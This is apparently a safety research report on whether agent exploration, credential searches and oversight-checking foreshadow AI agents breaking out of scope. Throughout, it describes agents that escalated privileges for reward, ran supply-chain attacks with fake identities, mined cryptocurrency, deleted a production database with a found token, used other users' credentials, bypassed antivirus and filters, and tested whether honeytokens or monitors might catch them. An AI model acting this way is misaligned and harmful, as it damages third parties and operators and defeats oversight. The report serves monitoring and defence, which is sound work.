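If 17 of the 19 actions came from one model, the task may not be what set them off. AISI's exercise is useful here because it gives the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, which leaves one for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the other five models.

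| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same rate, a gap this large would turn up by chance only about 2% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts). The true figure is probably higher, because the test assumes independent runs and some agents picked up accounts that an earlier one had left. Misconfigured prompts could also have widened the gap if they were spread unevenly across the models.

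The clean record of the other five models is weaker evidence than it looks. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model with Mythos 5's rate would have no incidents in nine runs about one time in eight. As a group, they clearly did better than Mythos 5. But a less capable model might never attempt anything as elaborate as an attack on an open-source project, so its clean runs may reflect a lack of skill more than restraint.

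AISI researchers later replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This behaviour was particularly common in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results. Newer models did better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated.

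The choice of model can't be the whole explanation either, because Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs and, as far as AISI could find, stayed within scope in the other 34.

About 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack ran on OpenAI's persistent internal model, and only about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is comparable in scale. These shares can't show whether the choice of model made a difference without the number of runs for each model, which neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues give. If the internal model also made up 95% of all runs, its agents were no more likely to take part in the attack than Sol's.

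A fairer comparison counts only the agents that had already reached the board. OpenAI's search for their transcripts found 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the roughly 700 attackers, 95% (about 665) came from the internal model and 5% (about 35) from GPT-5.6 Sol. So around 62% of the internal model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These percentages are approximate because the inputs are rounded and the two groups may have been active at different times. They still suggest that the internal model was more likely to join, even among agents that could read the same messages.

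OpenAI trained that model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. One of its training tasks shows how a blocked task can influence a model's later behaviour. The task told an agent to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and make the post's "updated" time show a particular value, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment broadly and found that its browser had root privileges. It used them to give itself root access, then changed the time. The training process rewarded this, as it would have rewarded an honest solution.

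The agent thus hit a block, explored and escalated its privileges in a single run, and the reward made that sequence more likely in future. OpenAI's retrospective review found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing increased over one of the training runs that produced the internal model. The company tries to fix faulty training tasks, but it runs so many that it struggles to ensure an agent can solve each one in the intended way. The model and the task are therefore not fully separate explanations, because a model's reaction to a blocked task depends partly on the blocked tasks in its training and on how it was rewarded for getting around them.

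An agent's instructions can affect whether it seeks more access, even when its tasks stay the same. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when the model ran with the software and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, instead of generic research prompts. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds. OpenAI stopped running the internal model on 25 July, so these experiments may not include the model that did most of the damage.

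The original ExploitGym instructions also set a limit, telling agents to use only the specified vulnerability and warning that any other approach would fail. Agents put enormous effort into getting around that rule. They may have treated it as a fact about scoring, and therefore as another obstacle to overcome, whereas the Codex prompt restricts what the agent may touch.

An operator can check for most of these conditions before a run begins. They are too common to justify an alarm on their own, because 22% of ExploitGym's tasks had never been solved by any model and developers train for persistence because long tasks need it. They are more useful for deciding which runs to watch closely or cut short. AISI is also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

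## Does exploring the sandbox predict an attempt to leave it?

An agent usually starts a run with some discovery, because it can't plan without knowing which tools it has and what it can reach. When an agent probes, it goes further and tries something to learn whether a limit holds. An operator who sees either behaviour needs to know whether it means a breakout is more likely, or whether agents that break out start the same way as other agents.

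### Probing that training rewarded

The best evidence for a link is that OpenAI found out-of-bounds probing rose over part of one training run for its internal model. In one example, an agent gave itself root access to change a post's timestamp and then earned a reward.

In another training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment holding the hidden copy, used this to reach the original program, and submitted an exact duplicate, which training also rewarded. Such behaviour was particularly common when tools or internet access that an agent expected were missing or broken.

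OpenAI counted exploring the sandbox and escalating privileges together, though. Its example of probing ends with root access, so part of the increase may be completed escalations rather than behaviour that preceded them. The trend also describes change over a model's training, not within an agent's run, so it could have given OpenAI a reason to distrust the model but not a way to identify which agents would break out.

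In the same review, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant over training, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. Tracking only the overall rate would have missed this rise.

In September 2026, Anthropic published experimental evidence that training of this kind matters, using a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The agent could get its flag only by taking over a simulated package store and then breaking into a simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic made the exploits easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic also tested a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route the designers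 did not intend. This variant attacked in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from roughly 26% to 52%.

The ordinary Opus 4.8 was one of the eight models that never attacked, so the extra training very probably made the difference. That supports OpenAI's explanation of why its own model behaved as it did. It is weaker evidence on whether exploration is a warning sign, because it compares two ways of training a model rather than agents that explored with agents that didn't.

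### Two earlier cases

Agents were finding openings in their test environments well before 2026. OpenAI's o1 model found a misconfiguration in Docker, the software that ran its container, according to digit.fyi, which traces the case to the system card OpenAI published for the model in 2024. (A container is a lightweight isolated environment that often serves as a sandbox.)

An opening like this can leave very little lead time. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) rates the difficulty of escape scenarios from 1 to 5. An exposed Docker control interface gets a 1, and the paper estimates that a security professional who knew the goal would need less than ten minutes. According to digit.fyi, frontier models frequently broke out in the scenarios based on common misconfigurations. But the paper measures what agents can do, and an agent that can use an opening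 may not try to.

The second case comes from the training of ROME, an agent model from Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations coming from the training servers. The alerts included attempts to probe or access internal network resources, and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across runs, and the team found that the firewall's timestamps matched training episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

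In one episode, the agent opened a tunnel to an outside address, a connection that can let someone outside get past the firewall. It also used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. No task requested or required either action.

The same set of alerts showed ROME probing the internal network and escaping through a tunnel, but *Let It Flow* does not give the order of these events. The probing may have come before the tunnel, after it, or in different runs. The paper also does not count the episodes in which the agent probed the network and went no further. The case shows that the same model under the same training can both probe and escape, which is roughly what OpenAI found a few months later. It does not show whether the probing would have warned of the escape.

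### Agents that explored and stayed inside

AISI's account of the July incident is the clearest counterexample. AISI notes that agents often explore a sandbox to understand what they can access, but that none tried to break out of this one or attack AISI's own systems.

The exercise had 122 runs. If agents explored in at least half of them, the absence of breakout attempts would suggest a true rate below about 5% in runs with exploration (at 95% confidence, assuming the runs were independent). However, these agents had little reason to escape because, unlike OpenAI's, they already had open internet access. Exploration would probably predict escape attempts better in a closed sandbox, where what an agent wants is more likely to be outside.

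*What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an AISI experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. AISI placed the agent in a sandbox on its research platform, cut off outside network access except for internal relays to language models, and told it to find out as much as possible about how and why it was there.

The agent identified AISI from domain names in the network configuration and in security certificates. It inferred an employee's full name from a username in the container's network settings, and the cloud provider from hardware identifiers. The agent's own configuration files showed how AISI routed its requests. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which the agent used to put together an accurate timeline of AISI's research.

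AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, and the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. When AISI added a relay to hide its internal addresses, the agent bypassed the relay by connecting directly to outside services and read AISI's name from their certificates.

The agent was doing what AISI had told it to do, so none of this is evidence about its intent. But it does make what an agent explores hard to use as a warning sign. Most of what the agent learned came from ordinary settings that a harmless agent might open to fix a connection, so a monitor can't assume that an agent knows little about its surroundings because it has read only its own configuration. The agent also went from reading settings to getting around a control without any change in its instructions, and someone watching only the commands would have seen what looked like a steady escalation.

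### Tasks that can only be solved out of bounds

Anthropic built simulated tasks that an agent could not complete within its limits, to test how readily its models overstep. It designed the tasks after four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

One set consists of capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises like ExploitGym. Anthropic misconfigured them so that the only solution lay outside the stated scope, on a simulated internet, and then counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

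In the other set, the agent gets a task in general software engineering, data engineering and machine learning, or running computer systems, rather than hacking, and cannot finish it without probing or breaking the sandbox boundary. For this set, Anthropic counted concrete attempts to cross the boundary.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action (capture the flag) | Runs with an attempted crossing (sandbox tasks) |
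|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A readiness to push at the sandbox was not a good general warning of severe actions. Across the eight models, the Spearman correlation between the rankings on the two measures was exactly zero (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary in the sandbox tasks, yet it took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking challenges. Sonnet 4.6 crossed most often but ranked in the middle for severe actions.

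Eight models are too few to rule out a real connection, and Anthropic has reservations about how precisely these tests rank its models. But the result is a reason for operators not to clear a model for one kind of work just because it stayed within its sandbox in another.

The percentages are probably too high to use as forecasts. The AI model that ran the simulations was trying to bring out bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often agents in ordinary use meet impossible tasks or ambiguous permissions. In addition, in every hacking challenge run with a severe action, the model correctly took its situation to be fake in some way.

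### How often probing stops short

Anthropic describes the same 59% for Mythos 5 both as probing the sandbox boundary and as attempting to cross it, so its figures can't show how many agents probed the boundary and then stopped. The sandbox tasks would be more useful if they counted those agents separately from the ones that tried to get through.

AISI's researchers did record how far each run got, in a test of a different kind of overstep. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each of which began with a summary of earlier attempts that had failed. They looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an agent plants malicious code in outside software that its target may use. They divided such an attack into five stages:

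- investigating a third party
- developing and testing an attack
- creating a fake identity
- influencing a human reviewer
- delivering the malicious code

Neither investigating a third party nor testing an attack locally affects anyone outside the exercise, so both could serve as warnings.

All eight models frequently investigated a third party, but they differed widely in how often they went on to attempt delivery. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

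These numbers allow a rough estimate of how often investigation led to an attack. An agent has to investigate a third party before it can attack it, so Mythos 5 must have investigated in every run in which it attempted a delivery. This means at least 60% of its investigations ended in an attempted delivery. None of Opus 5.5's did, in 300 runs. In this test, investigation was therefore a strong warning sign for Mythos 5 but not a warning sign for Opus 5.5.

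Developing and testing an attack separates the models somewhat better. Only Opus 5.5 never did this. GPT-5.5 did it at least occasionally and never attempted delivery, but its development and testing weren't necessarily a false alarm. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 didn't go through with an attack, the main reason in their chains of thought was a practical obstacle. For the other five models, the reason was mostly that an attack would be out of scope or harmful.

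Such obstacles appeared in AISI's earlier tests with the same set-up. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that runs often ended while the agent was trying to create a fake identity, because it kept failing a simulated CAPTCHA or couldn't get a disposable email address.

An agent that stops at an obstacle gives nearly as much warning as one that gets past it. This matters most when a developer replaces a model with a more capable one. The rate of attempted deliveries by OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5.5 to 7% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% with GPT-6 Astra, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that greater capability may partly explain the increase. GPT-6 Astra also stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes the 32% figure harder to interpret. Even so, failed attempts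 by an older model are a reasonable warning about its successor.

Even an overt step such as creating a fake identity did not always lead to an attempted delivery. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of 200 runs and attempted delivery in about 16. If all the attempts came from those 54 runs, about 30% of the runs with a fake identity led to an attempt. That share might have been higher if the runs had lasted longer, since Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of the 200.

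Anthropic came closest to measuring how often an agent explores without going further when it replayed one of its incidents, in which Claude Opus 4.7 encountered a real company's website. The researchers restarted the agent from points in the transcript and recorded what it did next. In 48% of the replays it only read pages or data. In 21% it changed something, tried to get past a login or scanned the system, and in 31% it left the site alone. About seven in ten of the replays that accessed the site therefore stopped at reading, but a replay covers only part of a run, so some of those agents might have gone further later.

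Reading was not harmless here, because it could include other people's data. But using it to predict more aggressive action would have been wrong more than half the time.

### A graded scale

"Exploration" covers too many behaviours to be a single warning sign. The scale below ranks them by how close they come to a boundary, starting with steps that nearly every agent takes.

| Step | Example | Use as a warning |
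|---|---|---|
| Reads its own settings | OpenClaw found an employee's username in its network settings | None without other signs |
| Maps what it can reach | Agents explored AISI's sandbox and stayed inside | Weak for one agent, though a rising rate across runs deserves attention |
| Investigates a system outside its task | All eight models did so in AISI's supply-chain tests | Depends on the model, from 0% to at least 60% precision |
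| Prepares a way across | An agent writes and tests an attack locally | Strong, and nothing outside the task has happened yet |
| Tries the boundary | An agent gave itself root access to change a timestamp | Already an escalation attempt |
| Tries again after a refusal | Mythos 5 looked for ways around an automatic block | Already an escalation attempt, and a reason to stop the run |

An agent may skip some of these steps. The July agents that found exposed tokens could use them without writing an exploit, and an agent that finds an open control interface may go from mapping the sandbox to escaping it in minutes. A monitor that waited for preparation would miss such cases.

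Preparation is the most useful warning sign among these steps because it is specific and comes early. An agent on an ordinary coding job rarely has a reason to write an attack on its own sandbox or on somebody else's software. In a hacking exercise, though, the operator may have asked the agent to develop an attack, so the monitor has to check whether the attack's target is within the task's scope.

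Some agents ask for permission before they act. Souly and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of its runs in the ten scenarios that had drawn the most out-of-scope behaviour in early testing. It always received the same automated reply, to continue using its best judgement, and treated this as permission in 44% of runs, or just over half of those in which it had asked. An operator who sees such a request can learn what the agent is considering in time to refuse. But GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so the absence of a request doesn't show that an agent is safe.

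An operator learns more from what an agent does after it is blocked than from anything earlier on the scale. When Anthropic simulated automatic blocks in a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions by slightly different routes and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target and went back to reconnaissance without attacking anything new. A monitor that treated all reconnaissance as a step towards escape would have wrongly counted this retreat as one.

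Retrying is also normal when something is merely broken, and a coding agent whose download fails may reasonably try another approved source. Retries count as a warning sign when they follow a limit somebody set on purpose, and an operator can make the two cases easier to tell apart by stating the limit clearly. Souly and colleagues added one sentence to GPT-6 Astra's instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In the replays of Opus 4.7, a notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the more aggressive actions from 21% to 2%, while reading fell only from 48% to 21%.

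Clear limits thus remove many of the ambiguous cases, leaving fewer agents, which knew the rule and went on anyway. They may not break the rule immediately. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope just before a harmful action by Mythos 5, the agent stopped in 90% of replays. When three of the agent's own turns separated the reminder from the action, it stopped in only 40%. Monitoring should therefore continue for at least the next several steps after an agent complies with a refusal.

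## What does a search for credentials reveal?

An agent that lacks a login it needs can ask the user for access or look for a credential that someone has left accessible. Searching for credentials is a more specific warning sign than general exploration, because few tasks require a password that the operator did not supply. It also suggests that the agent has chosen not to ask. The search gives less warning if the agent quickly uses what it finds.

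### Four steps from finding to using

An agent may find a credential by accident, for example when it opens a settings file to fix a connection and the file contains a password. It may also search for one. Once it has a credential, it may test it and then use it for something outside its task.

Coming across a credential is a weak sign that an agent will attempt privilege escalation. Agents routinely read credentials they are supposed to use, and the same file may contain others that they aren't supposed to use. An operator who learns that an agent has read a stray password has good reason to change it, but not yet much reason to suspect the agent.

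An operator can learn more from a search for credentials than from an event the agent did not choose. A search that follows an access error and goes beyond the task's files is usually the last useful warning before the agent tries to get in somewhere.

Checking whether a credential works is usually already an attempt at privilege escalation. An agent can learn something from the credential itself, such as its owner's name, but the only sure test is to present it to the service that issued it. If the service accepts it, the agent has entered an account that nobody gave it, even if it only asks for the account's name. A check that the service rejects is still an escalation attempt, because the first try counts. Detecting a check may still help an operator limit the damage, because most of the harm comes from what the agent does next.

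### Two coding agents that found tokens

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the sequence in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*:

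1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it met a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It used the token to send a single deletion request.

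PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it worked for everything in the account. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The deletion removed the production data and the backups stored in the same volume.

The nine seconds reported in headlines cover only the deletion. Neither Crane nor Railway gives the time between the error and the search, or between the search and the deletion, so the lead time is unknown. Crane contacted Railway publicly within ten minutes, quick for a person but far too late to prevent the deletion.

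In Crane's account, the agent decided to delete the volume before it searched for a token. If so, the search was a step in a plan the agent had already made, and its chain of thought might have given an earlier sign. But this order of events may rest partly on the agent's own explanation, and a model's explanation of its past behaviour can be plausible without being accurate.

The search on PocketOS's machine was the last step that looked different from authorised work. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's system treated the request that followed like one from any automated script, because the token was valid. Railway therefore had no obvious reason to question it.

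Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been narrower. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens were available but that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Either way, a monitor that judged the token's danger by its purpose would have badly underestimated the danger.

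The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the data and added a 48-hour delay to deletions of this kind. Such a delay gives an operator who misses the search for credentials two days to undo the deletion.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing report published at the model's release, describes a similar case inside the company. A user asked an agent to submit a code change on GitHub, but the agent wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system, found a misplaced GitHub token, and used it, aware that the token belonged to another user.

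Another case in the same card is harder to classify. An agent needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for Slack, the workplace chat service, on the computer it was running on, and used it to ask a chatbot a question in a public channel from its user's account. Anthropic had deliberately given this agent broad permissions, which may have covered reading the token, but the user had not agreed to let it post in their name.

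Neither company's account mentions a separate check of whether the tokens worked. The agents seem to have found out by using them, which leaves the search as the only step between lacking access and overstepping.

Anthropic ran a monitor on about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions and found further cases of the model aggressively acquiring tokens. Sampling like this can easily miss a sequence of actions. If Anthropic picked each action independently, the monitor would have covered both a search for a token and the token's later use only about 1% of the time.

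### Searches by newer models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes more aggressive searches. Earlier versions, which Anthropic's staff were already using, looked for credentials in the low-level data that an operating system keeps about running programs. In several cases they obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including some for messaging services and for source control, where a company keeps its code. They occasionally tried to get around obstacles in this way after the agent's own software had warned them not to.

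MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* lists searching for credentials among attackers' techniques. It also notes that some of the data searched is exposed for debugging, so an agent repairing a crashed program might have a legitimate reason to open it.

Whether a search for credentials is a warning sign or already an escalation therefore depends on how the agent searches. An agent that looks through files it is allowed to read has not yet gained any new access. Early versions of Mythos Preview took credentials from other programs' memory after Anthropic had chosen not to provide them, which was already an escalation. In such cases, the last useful warning comes before the search, when the agent finds that it lacks a credential or is told not to work around the problem.

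Anthropic's testing had not predicted this behaviour. Before letting staff use the model as an agent, the company held it back for 24 hours of alignment tests, in which it refused to steal root cryptographic keys even under pressure. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. Telling a model to steal a key tests whether it will obey a malicious request, not what it will do when an ordinary task needs a credential it doesn't have.

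Anthropic is fairly confident that the agents were trying to complete their users' tasks and had no hidden goal. That makes a search for credentials weak evidence of malice, but an agent trying to be helpful can still do a lot of damage with an administrator's token. The agents also often seem to have recognised that they were breaking rules. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during such episodes, it regularly found signs associated with rule violation and concealment, even where the chain of thought gave no clear indication of either. A record of the search may therefore be a better warning than the chain of thought.

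Attempts to get around restrictions, including searches for missing Slack or GitHub credentials, appeared in less than 0.01% of the model outputs that Anthropic monitored. They were most common when the agent lacked access it needed for its task, or when an outage or bug blocked it. None of the attempts Anthropic detected were subtle, although subtle ones would have been harder to detect.

The rate per session could be much higher, because a long session contains many outputs. If one output in 10,000 involved such an attempt, and the attempts were spread evenly, about 2% of sessions with 200 outputs would contain at least one. But a stuck agent probably tries several times in the same session, so fewer sessions would be affected. Anthropic also measured whole training episodes, and in about 0.2% of them it flagged the model for escalating its access when blocked.

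Anthropic gives the same ceiling of 0.01% for later models. Its card for Mythos 5.1 applies the ceiling to cases such as working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks. These figures can't show whether searches for credentials have become rarer, because they are only upper limits and don't count those searches separately.

Some escalations involve no search for credentials, so a monitor that looks only for such searches would miss them. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 describes an agent that accidentally lost its login during an evaluation and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Each guess was an attempt to use a credential, so there was no earlier search to detect. In Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, an agent lacked permission to edit the files its task involved. It left a script that would grant it access if an account with higher permissions ran the script,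 and it told the user what it had done.

An agent may also use a credential that another agent left behind. OpenAI says that during AISI's exercise in July, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. Axios reports that one of OpenAI's internal models found signing-key material from earlier agents' activity and used it to create a new administrator credential. The Hugging Face tokens found on 10 July also passed from one agent to others. When agents share credentials, the search may be in one agent's transcript and the overstep in another's.

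### Irregular's simulated company

System cards mostly describe agents that went wrong during real work, where nobody had planned the obstacle. The security company Irregular created obstacles deliberately for *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026. Researchers built a network for a fictional company and gave agents three office jobs. The agents' standing instructions did not mention hacking or security, but urged them to overcome errors and finish the work.

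| Job | Source of the request | Obstacle | What happened just before the overstep | Overstep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact in the company's wiki | An ordinary user | Only administrators could open the page | A lead agent ordered a second agent to exploit vulnerabilities, and the second agent found a secret key in the wiki software's source code | The second agent gained administrator access and read the page |
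| Download a file to a backup server | An attacker using the company's chat | Antivirus software blocked the file | The agent tried to turn off the antivirus and failed, then read an unrelated script that contained an administrator's password | The agent used the password to turn off the antivirus |
| Write a social media post from a technical document | A malicious user claiming management's approval | A filter blocked a post containing a password | Two agents came to treat the filter as a mistake to work around | The agents got the password past the filter |

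In the backup job, the agent found a credential without searching for one. It opened a script in its own tools folder while looking for another way to complete the download, and its next command used the password it found there. The agent had already tried to turn off the antivirus, which was itself an attempted overstep and a much clearer warning sign than opening a script.

The wiki job gave more warning, mostly in the messages between the two agents. The second agent at first correctly reported that the page was restricted and apologised for not completing the task. The lead agent had been instructed not to accept refusals, so it kept demanding new attempts and eventually told the second agent to use "every exploit". A monitor reading those messages could have raised an alarm before the second agent opened the source code. A monitor watching only the second agent's commands would have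 had less evidence, because developers routinely read source code.

The social media job is different because the agents already had the password in the document they were working from. They gained no new access, but they defeated a control the company had set up on purpose.

Irregular doesn't report how often the agents overstepped. Only the wiki job began with an honest request, and in the other two jobs the agents often refused. The successful download came from one run, and most runs of the social media job ended without a leak. The experiments therefore show in detail what can precede an overstep, but they can't be used to estimate how often oversteps happen. The forceful instructions probably made oversteps more likely, although Irregular argues that developers commonly use similar encouragement to improve an agent's performance.

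### How a honeytoken works

Since an agent can find a credential and use it in consecutive steps, some operators may prefer an alarm that goes off when a credential is used. One such alarm is a honeytoken, a fake credential that the operator leaves where an agent might look. It could, for example, appear to belong to an administrator. The token grants no access, but any attempt to use it alerts the operator.

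Honeytokens, which are decoy credentials, should give few false alarms because no legitimate task needs them. Suppose 10 of 100,000 runs end with an agent using a credential it was not given. An alarm triggered by credential searches might catch 8 of them but also go off in 1% of the harmless runs, or about 1,000. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be real. If a honeytoken caught 4 of the 10 and gave one false alarm, four of its five alarms would be real.

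A few uses of a planted fake password could still be harmless. An agent that a company has asked to find exposed passwords might test the fake one to see whether it works, and a developer might copy it by mistake. A planted file that raises an alarm when anyone opens it would raise more false alarms, because agents often open many files while looking for something else.

Of the four steps, a honeytoken detects the check, so it can't warn of that attempt, only of the next one, made with a real credential. The next attempt may follow very quickly, so the alarm is most useful if it automatically stops the agent.

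Whether the alarm from a fake credential comes in time also depends on which credential the agent tries first. If PocketOS had planted one fake Railway token, and the agent had been equally likely to try the fake or the real one first, there would have been a 50% chance of an alarm before the deletion. With four fakes, the chance would have been 80%. The fakes must also suit the agent's task, since an agent trying to delete a Railway volume has no use for a GitHub token.

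Honeytokens miss every escalation that doesn't involve a planted credential. They would not have caught the script in the Mythos 5 case or the password guessing by Opus 5, unless one of the guesses matched a fake account. They are also little help when an agent finds a real token on the public internet, because the operator can't control what else is there.

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card describes a similar test. Anthropic gave agents computer tasks that it had made impossible, and planted an obviously unwanted workaround in each as bait, such as credentials that would get the agent past a login. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to take the bait, but Anthropic gives no rates and does not report credentials separately from other kinds of bait. The test measured the models' willingness to take the bait, while an operator would need to know how many real escalations it would catch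 and how often harmless agents would touch it.

### Would an agent recognise the bait?

A capable agent may suspect that a conveniently placed administrator's token is a trap. Anthropic's examination of Mythos Preview's internal activity suggests that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main behavioural tests. This shows that a model can suspect a test without saying so, but the figure doesn't measure how often the model would spot a fake token during ordinary work, because those were not tests of honeytokens.

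If an agent leaves all stray credentials alone because it suspects a trap, the operator has achieved its goal. The danger is an agent that can tell fake credentials from real ones, because it could use only the real ones without setting off the alarm.

To avoid a fake token while still using real ones, an agent would have to tell them apart without trying them. An operator can make this difficult by giving the fake the same format as the real tokens and putting it where real ones tend to be. The fake's surroundings are more likely to show that it is fake, for example if it is in a folder that nobody has touched since the day it was planted.

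Agents have also ignored fairly obvious reasons for caution. Opus 4.6 used the GitHub token despite being aware that it belonged to someone else. It also misused an internal tool by turning on a setting whose name included a warning that anyone using it for another purpose would be fired. Agents don't necessarily stop when they think a situation is artificial, either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 used leaked credentials to enter a real company's database while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation.

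Agents may recognise honeytokens more often as models learn about particular traps. Anthropic publishes only limited details of its automated behavioural tests, partly so that future models don't learn the scenarios from their training data. Operators have the same reason to keep the design of their honeytokens private and to change it from time to time. Even then, they can learn much more from an alarm than from the absence of one, since a month without alarms could mean either that agents left stray credentials alone or that they had learned which ones to avoid.

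## Do agents check whether they are being watched before they overstep?

An agent that suspects a planted credential is bait has started to consider who set up its surroundings and why. People often describe this as checking whether anyone is watching, but the phrase covers three different behaviours:

- An agent can state a suspicion, writing that it may be in a test or a simulation without doing anything to find out.
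- It can test reality, for example by examining a website's security certificate to see whether the site is genuine.
- It can test oversight, by trying to find out whether anyone monitors its actions or how its work will be graded.

An agent that checks whether its environment is real may be acting responsibly, because an agent that wants to avoid harming real systems needs to know which ones are real. Checking for oversight has fewer innocent explanations, especially when the agent asks about monitors rather than about how to do well on its task.

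### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how agents judge their surroundings. It covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises, all built by one outside company. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration. The instructions also didn't list which systems were in scope. The four cases involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

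Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth when it discovered that the search had missed some. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

An internal research model came closest to checking before it acted. It worked on its target as intended until the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the missing machine, the model reached the public internet and spent about 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) testing whether it was real. A security certificate exactly matched the genuine one, but a well-known public storage folder was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet.

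The agent then scanned the addresses near its old target and decided the machines there were targets for other contestants. It used passwords and access tokens to break into one of them, downloaded files and installed a program to control it remotely. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

The model began its reality tests 175 actions before it began breaking into its neighbours, so a monitor would have had time to react. But the model had already committed a smaller overstep before the tests, when it reached the internet despite having been told it had no access.

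Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet much earlier, at its 30th action, using credentials it found in the exercise. By action 69 it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, because a document in the exercise suggested that a simulated employee would install it. It spent most of the run trying to open an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

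Mythos 5 published the package about 1,400 actions into the run, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One machine leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

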